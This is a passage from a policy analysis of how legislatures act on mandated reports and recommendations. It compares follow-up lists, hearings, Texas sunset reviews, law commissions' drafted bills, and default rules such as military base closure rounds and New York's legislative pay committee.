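CBS News credits the 2006 act with the agencies' better record. The act may well have helped, but CBS gives no rate from before 2006, and comparing agencies with lawmakers is a poor substitute for that earlier rate. An agency director can usually just order a change in procedure, while a law needs majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. Auditors also send the Legislature the problems that agencies lack the power to fix, which are often harder.

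Howle's lists are evidence against giving follow-up too much credit. They existed for much of the period that CBS examined and included most of what a reformer would ask for, such as the name of the responsible committee, yet lawmakers left about three quarters of the recommendations unenacted. However, the lists did not require legislators to explain themselves, and that requirement may be the part of the 2006 act that works.

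### How Congress treats GAO's recommendations

GAO, Congress's auditor, makes recommendations to agencies and to Congress, and calls those to Congress "matters for congressional consideration". GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) covers its work on duplicated programs and cost savings. Of the 145 matters GAO had put to Congress in this area since 2011, Congress had fully implemented 63 by March 2026, partly addressed 10 and not addressed 72. Agencies had fully implemented 1,475 of the 2,003 recommendations made to them.

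These figures exclude 165 other matters and recommendations that GAO closed as no longer valid because circumstances had changed. Some of them may have been good ideas that became outdated before anyone acted on them. Counting all 165 as failures would lower the share that Congress and the agencies together implemented from 72 to 66 percent.

GAO has also published a much higher figure for Congress. Its *Open Matters for Congressional Consideration* (2023) says Congress "has acted on" roughly 80 percent of matters since 2000. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) instead says nearly 80 percent have "closed", a category that includes matters that are no longer valid. The 2025 edition of *Recommendations for Congress* reports that Congress had acted on 573 of a little over 1,100 matters since 2000, or about half. Another 272 were still open, so roughly 255 must have closed without Congress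 acting on them.

| Whose recommendations | Addressed to | Made since | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California State Auditor | Agencies | Not stated | About 75% |
| California State Auditor | Legislature | 2015 | About 25% |
| GAO, duplication and cost savings | Agencies | 2011 | 74% |
| GAO, duplication and cost savings | Congress | 2011 | 43% |
| GAO, all subjects | Congress | 2000 | About 50% |

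Legislators have a lower rate than agencies in both places. GAO tracks both kinds of recommendation on a public website, where anyone can download a spreadsheet and filter it for Congress or agencies. Congress still has the lower rate, which suggests that the lack of a public list explains only part of the gap in California. That gap is about 50 percentage points, compared with 31 at the federal level. The 2006 act could explain the difference, but so could the different subjects the two auditors work on. California's lawmakers have also had less time, because CBS's count begins four years later than GAO's.

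About 75 percent of all GAO's recommendations take effect within four years, according to GAO's *Recommendations*, but more than half of the 277 matters still open before Congress in April 2026 were over five years old. The oldest dates from 2001, when GAO recommended that Congress consider commissioning a panel to study how the government should organize food safety, which would in effect mean ordering another report. GAO found no bill in the current or previous Congress to commission the panel.

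### What hearings add

A hearing makes at least some members learn what is in a report, and makes officials answer for it in public. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) collected the text of every published House committee hearing from 1999 to 2016 and found that members, on average, participated in only a quarter of their committees' hearings. They participated even less when the hearing involved an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, whose reports closely resemble mandated audits. The typical committee member therefore takes no part in the discussion, though one interested chair may be enough to get a bill started.

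There is some evidence that hearings change what agencies do. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill matched congressional hearings and other oversight to agencies' mistaken payments to contractors and clients, which Congress has been trying to reduce since the early 2000s. They estimated that hearings led to later declines in these payments, although the declines were small compared with the size of the problem.

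This is better evidence than most because it measures the same kind of failure across government and tracks what happened after the hearing. But it measures changes in agency behavior, not new law. An official who fears a second bad hearing can fix a payment system without a vote, while a legislator who decides after a hearing that the law should change still has to persuade a few hundred colleagues. Hearings could therefore affect new laws less than they affect payments. The effect could also be larger, since legislators have more control over their own bills than over an agency's accounts.

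Committees also choose what to hold hearings on. Reynolds and Maehr observe in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (2023) that congressional committees tend to pay less attention to overseeing the executive when the president's party controls their chamber. If that holds for agency reports, the same report could get a hearing in one Congress and none in the next. When a hearing on a report is followed by a law, the political interest that led to the hearing may also have led to the law.

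Reynolds and Maehr also point out that party leaders have taken control of much of the legislative agenda, and that committees have responded by using oversight to influence policy. On this account, committees hold some hearings as a substitute for bills they cannot get to the floor. Counting hearings as progress toward a law would then include some of the cases where a law was least likely.

### What a dedicated committee adds

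California already has a Joint Legislative Audit Committee, which reviews audit requests from any legislator and holds oversight hearings. Yet lawmakers enacted only about a quarter of the auditor's recommendations to them. One likely reason is that this committee decides what the auditor investigates, while other committees decide what happens to the bills. Howle had to name a separate policy committee for each recommendation in her lists. The members who cared enough to request an audit may therefore have no say over the resulting bill.

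Virginia links reports to legislation more closely. Its Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission consists almost entirely of legislators from both chambers, some of whom also sit on the committees that write the state budget. These members oversee the studies, and staff present the findings to them in public meetings. Members then draft, introduce and defend bills to carry out the recommendations.

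In principle this makes legislators more likely both to read the report and to draft a bill from it. It also helps with the lack of a sponsor, because a commission member who oversaw a study for a year has some reason to want a result from it. Colleagues who attended the same briefing don't need the case explained from the beginning.

A high enactment rate in Virginia would still be weak evidence that the commission causes laws to pass, because legislators choose many of the subjects and the staff know which members will have to sponsor the bills. Sunset commissions offer a better test because they review agencies on a fixed schedule. Virginia's arrangement could also have a drawback if a commission of legislators avoids subjects that would embarrass the majority or recommends less than the evidence supports.

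### What follow-up adds

A 2022 defense act requires GAO to send congressional leaders and the oversight committees a yearly list of the matters on which Congress has not acted. The list includes any current or recent bill that would deal with each matter.

The early results do not suggest that the list has had a large effect. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2025) counted 8 matters that Congress had fully addressed since the June 2024 list, and the 2026 edition counted 11 more. By comparison, Congress acted on 573 matters between 2000 and early 2025, or about 23 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 573 may include matters that Congress addressed only in part, and recent Congresses have passed few laws of any kind. Still, a large effect should be visible by now, and the number of open matters rose from 218 in June 2023 to 272 in March 2025 and 277 in April 2026.

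The share of open matters with a bill that would at least partly address them rose from 33 percent in the 2025 list to 37 percent in the 2026 list. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because both lists counted bills introduced since the start of 2023 and the later one covered an extra year of bills.

A yearly list costs little to produce and helps members who are looking for a bill to find one, but it does not give anyone a reason to look. California's 2006 act goes further by requiring a particular agency to explain its inaction publicly. It is not obvious how to require the same of a legislature, since no single member is responsible for its failure to pass a law. The nearest equivalent would be to require the chair of the responsible committee to reply to each recommendation in writing, with reasons, by a set deadline. A chair who opposed a recommendation could say so in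 a paragraph, and the public would at least know which recommendations the chair had rejected and which had received no reply.

California may soon offer some evidence on whether tracking recommendations helps them become law. CBS News' *California's Unfinished Business* is a database of a decade of recommendations, the bills lawmakers introduced for each, and what became of those bills. A researcher could use it to compare how often recommendations made before and after the auditor's lists stopped in early 2023 became law, provided that both groups had the same number of years to be enacted. Many legislators are new and had not seen the older recommendations, so the database may reach people who would have acted if they had known. But John Harabedian, the new chair of the audit committee, told CBS that he hopes to deal with some of the backlog this year and more of it next year. If the enactment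 rate now rises, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the database and how much to a chair who had already decided to act.

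## Sunset reviews that force a vote

An agency or law under sunset review expires unless legislators pass a bill to renew it, whereas ignoring an ordinary report leaves the law unchanged. Opponents of change can therefore win after an ordinary report by keeping a bill off the agenda, which is usually easy. In a sunset review, even people who want to keep the agency as it is need a bill, so they have to bargain with whoever could stop it.

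Suppose an agency's supporters value it at 10 points and a proposed reform would take away 3 of those points. After an ordinary report, they will block the reform, because they would have 10 points without it and 7 with it. If the agency is about to expire, doing nothing leaves them with 0, so they will accept the reform, and would even accept one that took away 9. The expiry date gives power to anyone who can block the renewal, whether they want to enact an auditor's best idea or do a favor for a donor.

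The threat of abolishing an agency leads to reform only if it is believable. If everyone knows the legislature will never close the state's prisons, the prison department's supporters can reject reforms and wait for a renewal without changes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* treats the threat of termination and the review as separate parts of a sunset measure. Texas has both, but a law can have an expiry date without requiring a review. The tax cuts of George W. Bush's first term, for example, had expiry dates, but no commission had to study them.

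### The Texas procedure

Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 entities are due for review over the next 12 years. Some, such as river authorities, go through review without facing abolition.

The agency must first send the commission an evaluation of its own work, including its problems. This is due by September of the odd-numbered year before the legislative session that will decide the agency's future. The agency must also list every report that a statute requires of it and judge whether each is still needed. The commission later recommends keeping or ending each reporting requirement.

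The commission's staff then study the agency, starting with whether Texas needs it. They invite comments from the public and keep them confidential, so a license holder can complain without the agency finding out. They then publish a report with recommendations.

Next, the commission holds a public hearing on the report, where the agency responds and anyone may testify. It meets again to vote on which changes to recommend. Ten of its 12 members are legislators, five from each chamber, and the other two represent the public. The leaders of the two chambers appoint all 12.

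The commission has its recommendations drafted as a bill, which goes through the normal committees. Legislators can remove recommendations or add new ones, and the governor can veto the bill. If the bill passes, the agency usually continues for another 12 years. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business. The process takes almost two years, according to an official quoted by the Texas Comptroller.

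By the time the legislature votes, ten of its members have dealt with the report and someone has written the bill. In the invented example near the start, 17 of 1,000 mandates ended in a law. If every report were delivered and read, and a bill were drafted from each one, that number would rise to 180, even if the expiry date did not make legislators more likely to pass the bill.

The Texas Lottery Commission's case gives agencies some reason to worry. Sunset staff found that its leaders often played a passive role in critical functions, and the sunset commission ordered a second review. The legislature let the renewal bill die after what the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) calls a series of missteps by the agency. The agency ended, and the legislature used a different bill to move the lottery to the state's licensing department, ban services that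 buy tickets for customers and set a new expiry date of September 2029.

### How much the enactment rate shows

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. That is about three times the rate CBS News found for the California State Auditor's recommendations to lawmakers. In 603 reviews since 1977, Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and merged or transferred another 54. Only about 7 percent of reviews ended in abolition, or 16 percent counting mergers and transfers.

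The commission produces these figures itself and updates its report on each agency after the session to show what the legislature did. In 2025, lawmakers adopted 100 statutory recommendations, or 78 percent, which implies a total of about 128. The commission's guide gives 76 percent for the same session because it includes requests for funding, which lawmakers adopted less often. The Texas State Auditor's Office checks the commission's recommendations for management changes that agencies can make without a new law. In *A Report on the Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (2024), the office verified the status of 37 of these recommendations and relied on the agencies' own accounts for another 85.

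The Texas Comptroller compares the 80 percent with a passage rate of roughly 20 percent for bills in general. The comparison probably overstates the sunset process's power, because any member can introduce a bill with no prospect of passing, while a sunset bill starts with the support of a commission that the leaders of both chambers appointed. Bills the leadership already backed would be a fairer comparison.

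The commission also votes down some recommendations before anyone calculates the enactment rate. Suppose the staff make 100 recommendations, the commission drops 20 that would never pass, and the legislature enacts 64 of the remaining 80. The commission could correctly report a rate of 80 percent, although only 64 percent of the staff's proposals became law. Staff may also leave out ideas they expect the commission to reject.

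Some recommendations are also easy to adopt. The commission applies a standard set to every agency, including putting members of the public on the agency's board and letting people comment at meetings. These may be worthwhile, but legislators have seen them many times before, and each can count as much as a proposal to restructure a whole department.

The 2025 session allows a small test of how much the expiry date matters, because nine of the 12 entities reviewed did not face abolition. Five of the eight sunset bills dealt only with such entities, and four of them passed. Of the three bills for agencies that could expire, two passed and the Lottery Commission's did not. Eight bills are far too few to be conclusive, and the four that passed without a threat of abolition concerned river authorities and had no effect on the budget. Still, the results suggest that part of the Texas record comes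 from having a commission of legislators and a drafted bill, which a state could have without any expiry date.

The fifth bill, for the Texas Ethics Commission, failed, so the commission's sunset review, like most ordinary reports, led to no new law. The agency continues to operate, and its next review is in 12 years.

The results vary from session to session. In 2023 the legislature passed all 15 sunset bills, covering 21 entities, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Implementation of 2023 Sunset Recommendations* (2025). Legislators can also change which agencies are scheduled for review at every session, and they sometimes order an extra review of a subject that interests them.

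### How states adopted sunset laws and dropped them

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and Alabama, Florida and Louisiana followed the same year. According to Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, another 19 states passed sunset laws in 1977 and 13 more did by 1981, bringing the total to 36. Most of these laws roughly followed a model law from Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group.

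The early results were mixed. *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981* (March, 1982) described the state's first five years of sunset review as a process of trial and error that made some mistakes but eventually became cost-effective. Daniels reports that states nationwide terminated 271 boards and agencies within six years of Colorado's law. The total reached 325 by January 1989, an increase of only about 54 over the next six or seven years.

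One explanation is that the first reviews removed the boards that nobody would defend, leaving harder cases. Another is that fewer states were conducting reviews. By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Some of those 12 had terminated many agencies, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas. Florida still had its law and had terminated 90 agencies, but it had created 104 others.

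South Carolina ended its sunset reviews in 1998 because they cost much more than the state gained from eliminating programs, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Florida ended its reviews in 2011. The number of states that have ended them altogether is hard to determine because the counts use different definitions.

| Count | States that had ever adopted | States that had ended or suspended |
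|---|---|---|
| Daniels, as of about 1990 | 36 | 12 |
| Survey of 45 states, 2001 | 32 | 16 |
| Baugus and Bose, from a 2010 table | 47 | 5 |

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, took the last row from a Council of State Governments table that also counts states that only attach expiry dates to particular laws. Several of the 12 states that dropped out early, including Illinois, Nevada and Delaware, appear in that table with active programs, so some states must have returned to sunset programs. Wyoming appears both as an active state and as one that repealed its law. The table therefore doesn't show that support for sunset reviews grew among states after 2001.

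Interest in sunsets returned in 2025, when a federal executive order told certain agencies to put expiry dates on their regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that existing rules covered by the order would expire after a year and new ones after at most five, unless the agency extended them after public comment on their costs and benefits. This resembles the Texas process in some ways, but the agency decides whether to renew a rule, so Congress would not have to vote.

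### What the comparative studies found

Early researchers mostly studied which states adopted sunset laws, and less often whether the laws worked. Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson (1981) used a statistical method to identify the characteristics that best separated states with sunset laws from those without. According to Daniels's summary of their results, the states that adopted the laws tended to have less professional legislatures, little conflict between the parties and large administrations. In his own research, Daniels found that states usually slow to adopt new policies tended to adopt sunset laws quickly. Both findings suggest that weaker legislatures saw sunset reviews as a way to help them supervise agencies.

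In *Sunset*, Kearney (1990) reviewed the earlier research and surveyed the adopting states in 1988 and 1989. He concluded that changes to surviving agencies mattered more than terminations. He also found that the states that dropped their sunset laws, apart from Illinois, had legislatures with little capacity for intensive reviews. Together with the earlier finding, this is rather discouraging, because the legislatures that most wanted help were often the least able to use it.

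An earlier Common Cause survey (a copy is in the Alaska Legislature's files) found that two thirds of respondents from sunset states thought greater efficiency and accountability had been main benefits. Legislators in at least a sixth of the states conducting reviews could document savings. The survey may overstate the benefits, because Common Cause had promoted the reform and people who run a program tend to think well of it.

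Baugus and Bose collected 505 sunset reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014, and found that legislatures had eliminated 104 of the boards or laws reviewed, or 21 percent. But Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent, and four states eliminated none. In a separate, admittedly unscientific sample of 15 reviews, seven ended in renewal with significant changes and five in renewal without them.

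They argue that legislatures keep sunset laws mainly as a bargaining tool. Most state legislators work part-time, while the governor runs the agencies all year. Legislators can't credibly threaten a whole department's budget to correct one small board, but they can credibly threaten the board if they occasionally let one expire, as Texas did with the board that licensed its dentists. This fits the interviews and the outcomes, but the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the boards would have changed or closed without a review.

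The newest study, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), attempts such a comparison using state data from 1963 to 2022. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, they compared changes in states that adopted sunset laws at different times with changes elsewhere. They also built artificial comparison states from weighted averages of real ones. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary by Quandt, reports that adoption was associated with a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years, and that the gains tapered off after about five.

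An effect that large is hard to believe for a procedure that mostly reviews licensing boards and small agencies. The 1976 and 1977 adopters included Alaska, Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma, all of which were growing richer from high oil prices. Alaska passed its law the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Quandt acknowledges that the estimate shrinks meaningfully when states without a good match are excluded, and that some groups of adopters show no gain or even a loss. Still, the pattern of early gains that fade matches the pace of terminations, which also slowed after the first few years. These findings don't measure whether legislators enacted the reviews' recommendations.

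### The case against

Baugus and Bose estimate that a sunset review takes several hundred to several thousand hours of work, and South Carolina decided that reviews cost too much. Texas, by contrast, reports a return of $17 for every dollar spent on its sunset commission since 1985, though much of that return is forecast. The 2025 reviews are projected to save about $135 million over five years. One requirement, that the prison system place inmates in rehabilitation programs faster, is expected to save more than that, but the cost of other recommendations reduces the total. The savings depend on whether the prisons can place inmates faster.

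The Texas return also seems to be falling. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put it at $27 per dollar over the 27 years to 2009, with savings of about $784 million and costs of $29 million. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the reviews since then have returned about $9 per dollar. That would still be worthwhile, and the decline would make sense if the early reviews found the easiest savings.

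Renewal can also become routine, especially if agencies learn how to get through a review. The Archbridge Institute's summary recommends requiring a real vote and forbidding automatic extensions. Some agencies work well and need no new law, so a routine renewal isn't always a failure. It becomes a problem when legislators renew an agency without considering recommendations that would have improved it.

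Some critics in Texas think the regular committees should supervise agencies instead. Texas Monthly's *Sunrise, Sunset* argues in reply that those committees are "wedded to the status quo" and that agencies court their chairs. This may be too harsh on the chairs, but regular committees have no deadline for acting on an agency. The article also says that a self-examination every 12 years is hardly an oppressive burden.

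The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants smaller government, argues instead that interest groups use sunset bills to expand agencies, because the legislature has to pass the bills anyway. It proposes repealing the provisions that force the legislature to pass them and having the commission concentrate on abolition. The repeal would remove much of the pressure on interest groups, but also the pressure on legislators and agencies. An abolition recommended by the commission would then need a majority vote, like any other bill.

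Baugus and Bose began with a similar suspicion, that legislators use the threat of termination to collect donations and favors from the groups that depend on a board. They looked for indirect signs, such as sunset committees that were more partisan than the legislature or that included its leaders. Among 25 states with usable information, only one showed both. They concluded that this happens but doesn't explain why legislatures keep sunset reviews. The test is weak, since a lobbyist can donate to a member of a balanced committee. Comparing donations to the same legislators before, during and after a review would be more informative.

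Legislators can also hold up a must-pass bill to gain leverage in a dispute about something else. In 2017 the regular session in Texas ended without a bill to keep the Texas Medical Board and four smaller licensing agencies alive. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, wanted the House to act on property taxes and on a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the unfinished renewal gave him a way to press for a special session. The governor called one, and legislators quickly renewed the agencies, but the bathroom bill failed. The delay therefore allowed more time for debate but did not get the bathroom bill passed, perhaps because few people believed that Texas would stop licensing doctors. The threat was also weaker because the agencies would have had a year to wind down before closing.

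### If a safety law had an expiry date

Most of the evidence on sunset reviews comes from agencies and licensing boards. Members of a licensed profession often want their board to survive because it keeps out competitors, so legislators can demand reforms from them in return for renewal. Companies subject to a safety law, by contrast, may be better off if it lapses. They can wait, or offer to drop their opposition in return for a weaker version. In the invented example, the law's supporters value it at 10 points and would accept changes that removed 9 of those points to keep it.

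This risk applies to any safety law with an expiry date. Legislators could renew the law out of habit or strengthen it after an accident, but its opponents can end it without a majority if someone such as a committee chair or governor blocks the renewal bill. Congress passed a ban on certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit and did not renew it, so the ban lapsed in 2004.

Sobel and Dove's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (2016) compared the review procedures of all 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective at reducing the level of regulation. That is a success if the rules removed were useless, but the finding doesn't show whether they were. A legislature that wants to keep a protection should therefore be wary of attaching a sunset provision to it.

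Kysar (2011) argues that temporary laws make planning harder for both public and private actors. A company might put off an expensive safety measure in the last year before a law expires, in case the law isn't renewed. Kysar also argues that temporary laws increase what legislators can extract from interest groups. Gersen (2007) is more favorable, and argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary laws should be the rule in certain well-specified areas. New technology might be one of them, since legislators will know more about it in five years. However, Kysar doubts that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information. An expiry date alone doesn't produce any, so someone would have to complete a study before the vote.

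The other objections depend more on the design. A single law needs a review only every few years, so the cost should be modest. The risk that legislators will threaten to block renewal to win concessions is greatest for a law that nearly everyone wants to keep, because blocking it would hurt the most people. Renewal is most likely to become routine if nobody has to write a review, or if the legislature can extend the sunset date with a line in the budget.

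A legislature could get much of the benefit of sunset review without the risk of a lapse by copying what Texas does with its river authorities. A safety law with no expiry date, such as SB 53, could still have a fixed review date, a committee of legislators that must vote on the recommendations, and a bill to carry them out. If the bill failed, the protections would remain. But reviewers could no longer use the threat of expiry to make reluctant parties bargain, and some bills would end like the Ethics Commission's, with nothing changed until the next review.

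## Reports that come with a drafted bill or take effect unless rejected

Some reports come with a drafted bill, as in Texas's sunset reviews, where the reviewing body attaches statutory text to its recommendations. Under a default rule, a recommendation takes effect unless the legislature votes it down, so nobody has to draft or pass a bill.

In the invented example of 1,000 mandates, if attaching a drafted bill raised the chance that a reader turns the report into a bill from 0.4 to 0.9, the number of laws would rise from 17 to about 39. If every report delivered in time took effect by default and legislators rejected one in 20, the total would be 684. No legislature would let most of the reports it orders take effect by default, and the known cases come from only a few subjects.

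### How California's law commission gets its bills passed

The California Law Revision Commission, created in 1953, looks for defects in state law and proposes corrections. Except for technical and minor defects, it may study only topics the Legislature authorizes, usually through a list it approves at least once every two years. The latest list, in the commission's *2025-2026 Annual Report (Staff Draft)* (2026), has 14 topics, some with limits. For example, the commission may reorganize the statutes on toxic substances but may not change their legal effect. The California Legislature's 2026 resolution on the list would require the commission to describe any major change in a project's scope.

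The commission has some influence over the list too. Its memorandum *New Topics and Priorities* (2025) describes a yearly review in which the commission decides whether to ask for changes. One topic it wanted to add in 2026 was the reporting duties the state places on local education agencies.

A study sometimes begins with a background paper by a law professor or a practicing lawyer. The commission then publishes a tentative recommendation and considers public comments before settling on a final version, which includes the text of the proposed law and an official comment explaining each section. Opponents can therefore object to the wording before there is a bill.

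The staff also look for a legislator to introduce each bill, according to the commission's *2026 Legislative Program (Status Report)* (2026). In January 2026, a senator and former commissioner had agreed to carry a bill on equal rights. A current commissioner, who chairs the Assembly's Rules Committee, had agreed to carry the list of topics. The commission has seats for one member of each house and for the Legislative Counsel, whose office drafts bills. When a committee takes up a commission bill, that committee's members and staff also receive the recommendation.

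Since it began work, the commission has submitted 436 final recommendations with proposed legislation, and the Legislature has enacted 405 (93 percent) of them in whole or substantial part. By CBS News's count, the Legislature enacted only about a quarter of the State Auditor's recommendations to it.

The 93 percent figure covers seven decades, so it includes recommendations that took many years to pass. It leaves out studies that ended without proposed legislation, and someone has to judge what counts as a "substantial part." The rate for a single year can also mislead. The Legislature enacted none of the commission's recommendations in 2025, but the commission's *2025 Legislative Program (Final Report)* (2025) explains that the commission had not approved any new final recommendation before that year's deadline for introducing bills.

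Differences in subject matter probably explain much of the gap between the commission and the auditor. Few people will oppose a clearer arrangement of the fish and game statutes, whereas an auditor often asks legislators to spend money or to supervise an agency that doesn't want to be supervised. Legislators also authorize the commission's topics in advance, which rules out some subjects they would refuse to act on.

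### A contested draft

Powerful groups oppose the commission's recent draft on antitrust law. In 2022 the Legislature asked the commission to study whether to revise the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. Under the act, prosecutors could sue companies for acting together to suppress competition, but not a single company acting alone. The commission hired an expert and set up eight working groups of academics and practitioners. On 30 January 2026 it approved a recommendation to extend the law to single companies, according to its *2026 Legislative Program (Status Report on AB 1776)* (2026).

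Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry put the proposal into AB 1776. The bill at first used the commission's wording verbatim and then changed in response to stakeholders' concerns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The Daily Journal's *Business groups push back on bill to expand California's antitrust law* (2026) reported that the state's Chamber of Commerce called the commission's study "unfinished". The commission was still studying other parts of antitrust law.

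The bill needed 41 votes to pass the Assembly and got 44, with 17 members opposed and 19 absent or not voting, according to Paul, Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California's Cartwright Act in Senate Committee After Passing Assembly* (2026). In August a Senate committee amended it so that only public prosecutors could bring the new lawsuits. The next day, the commission's staff described the amendments in *2026 Legislative Program* (2026) solely from what they had heard at the hearing, because the text was not yet in print.

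The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the new provisions, and they must prove that the company has "substantial market power", according to the National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026). Economic Liberties, a campaign group that backed the bill, objects in its statement *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* that companies can now defend harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) called the result a "hollow victory" for some of the bill's biggest supporters.

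The bill became law eight months after the recommendation, which is fast for a contested subject, and it kept the central idea. The draft gave the bill's author a starting point, but it didn't protect the parts that business groups disliked most. The commission will presumably count the act as a success, while supporters who mainly wanted private lawsuits may count it as a failure. This is only one case, and the bill also had the backing of unions and consumer groups, which most law commission recommendations lack.

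### England and Wales, and the duty to explain delay

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which Parliament created in 1965, also consults on proposals and usually attaches a draft bill to its final reports. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), 171 of its 262 law reform reports, or 65 percent, have led to a change in the law in whole or in part. This figure also includes reports that the government has accepted and begun to implement.

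Its rate is well below California's, even though it counts changes made "in part" and California requires enactment "in substantial part". One plausible reason is that the government controls most of the time for bills in Westminster, so a report that every party likes can still wait for years behind the government's own program. Governments have rejected 31 reports outright and accepted 25 that are still waiting for implementation. Another 19 are waiting for a reply, and 6 were accepted but will not be implemented.

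The Law Commission Act 2009 tried to deal with these delays by requiring a minister, the Lord Chancellor, to report to Parliament every year on which proposals the government has implemented, its plans for the others, and any it has decided not to implement. This resembles California's 2006 act on audit recommendations, except that the official who must explain the delay belongs to the government that controls the timetable.

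Ministers have not kept to the yearly schedule. The eighth edition of the UK Government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* covers five years, from January 2018 to January 2023, and the ninth covers the following year. The tenth and most recent runs to January 2026, so ministers have produced ten reports for the first 16 years of a yearly duty.

The duty has had no obvious effect on the implementation rate of Law Commission reports, which was roughly two thirds when the act passed and still is. However, recent reports have had less time to become law, so the unchanged rate could hide some improvement. If the government eventually implemented every report now awaiting a reply or action, the rate would reach 82 percent. A better test would compare how many reports became law within, say, five years of publication before and after 2009.

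The House of Lords also introduced a special procedure for the commission's bills, which moves part of the debate off the floor of the House. Bills qualify only if they are uncontroversial, which generally means the front benches of all parties support them in principle. Twelve bills have used the procedure since a trial in 2009, or fewer than one a year. They include acts on trusts, insurance, charities and arbitration. Another, an act on property rights in digital assets, became law in December 2025, about two years after the commission's report.

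Proposals outside that procedure can take much longer. A 2016 recommendation to protect people who pay into Christmas savings clubs took effect in January 2026 as part of a wider consumer law. The government never fully implemented reports from 2003 and 2004 on compulsory purchase, the power of public authorities to buy land without the owner's consent. The commission is reviewing the subject again and plans to publish another draft bill in 2027.

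### Closing military bases by default

The best-known U.S. rule that puts a report's recommendations into effect unless they are rejected grew out of the difficulty of closing military bases, which a drafted bill could not solve. By the 1980s the Defense Department had more bases than it needed, and most members of Congress probably agreed. But each base supported jobs in some member's district, and that member would fight hard to keep it. A 1977 law required studies and notice to Congress before any large closure, and over the next decade the department closed almost no major bases.

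Congress tried a new procedure for closing military bases in 1988 and revised it in the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990. Under the 1990 act, the Secretary of Defense proposed a list of closures using published criteria. An independent commission, whose members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed, held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to approve or return the whole list. After he approved it, Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. If Congress did nothing, the department had to close the bases.

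This made rejection very difficult. A member whose district was on the list needed the votes of a majority of colleagues, most of whose districts were not on it, and could not win them over by amending the list. The president could also veto the resolution. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if all 435 members voted.

| Round | Major closures (counts vary slightly) | Vote on rejecting the list |
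|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House, 43 to 381 |
| 1991 | 26 | House, 60 to 364 |
| 1993 | 28 | Senate, 12 to 83 |
| 1995 | 27 | House, 75 to 343 |
| 2005 | About 24 | House, 85 to 324 |

Congress never came close to rejecting a closure list. The first commission reported in December 1988, almost a year before the Berlin Wall fell, and closures that had been nearly impossible for a decade went ahead. The same kind of legislators faced the same kind of local pressure before and after, so this is unusually strong evidence that the procedure made the difference. The rounds of the 1990s are weaker evidence because the end of the Cold War would have led to some closures anyway.

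The procedure was good at getting recommendations carried out, but it did not ensure that they were good. GAO later found that the cost of carrying out the 2005 round had risen from $21 billion to about $35 billion, while the expected savings over 20 years had fallen from about $36 billion to about $10 billion. In the 2010s the Defense Department repeatedly asked for another round, and Congress refused. A default rule binds legislators only after they agree to start the process, and the disappointing results of 2005 gave them a reason not to.

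### New York's pay committee

Legislators dislike voting to raise their own pay, so several states give the decision to a commission. New York's 2018 budget law created a committee to recommend pay for legislators and senior officials. Its recommendations would have the force of law unless the legislature changed or rejected them by statute before 1 January 2019. The committee recommended raising legislators' base salary, which had been $79,500 since 1999, to $110,000 in 2019, $120,000 in 2020 and $130,000 in 2021.

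The committee also recommended strict limits on legislators' earnings from other jobs. The legislature did nothing, so the first raise took effect. In 2019 a trial court ruled that the committee had exceeded its powers by restricting outside income. The court struck down the limits and the two later raises, which the committee had tied to them. New York's highest court upheld the basic arrangement in 2022.

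The committee's salary figure became law without trouble, but its new rule about what legislators may do did not. Much of the difference came from the wording of the 2018 law, which gave the committee the job of making a judgment about pay. A legislature can also delegate salary decisions fairly safely because everyone knows what kind of decision to expect. If it delegated the power to create new duties, it would have to anticipate the duties, who would enforce them and what the penalties would be, which would mean writing most of the law itself.

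### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain Medicare spending. If the program's chief actuary projected that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the board had to propose cuts. The health secretary then had to carry them out unless Congress passed a different plan that saved as much. The act barred the board from rationing care or raising premiums. To protect the board from Congress, the act created a special procedure for abolishing it that was available only in 2017 and required the votes of three fifths of each chamber.

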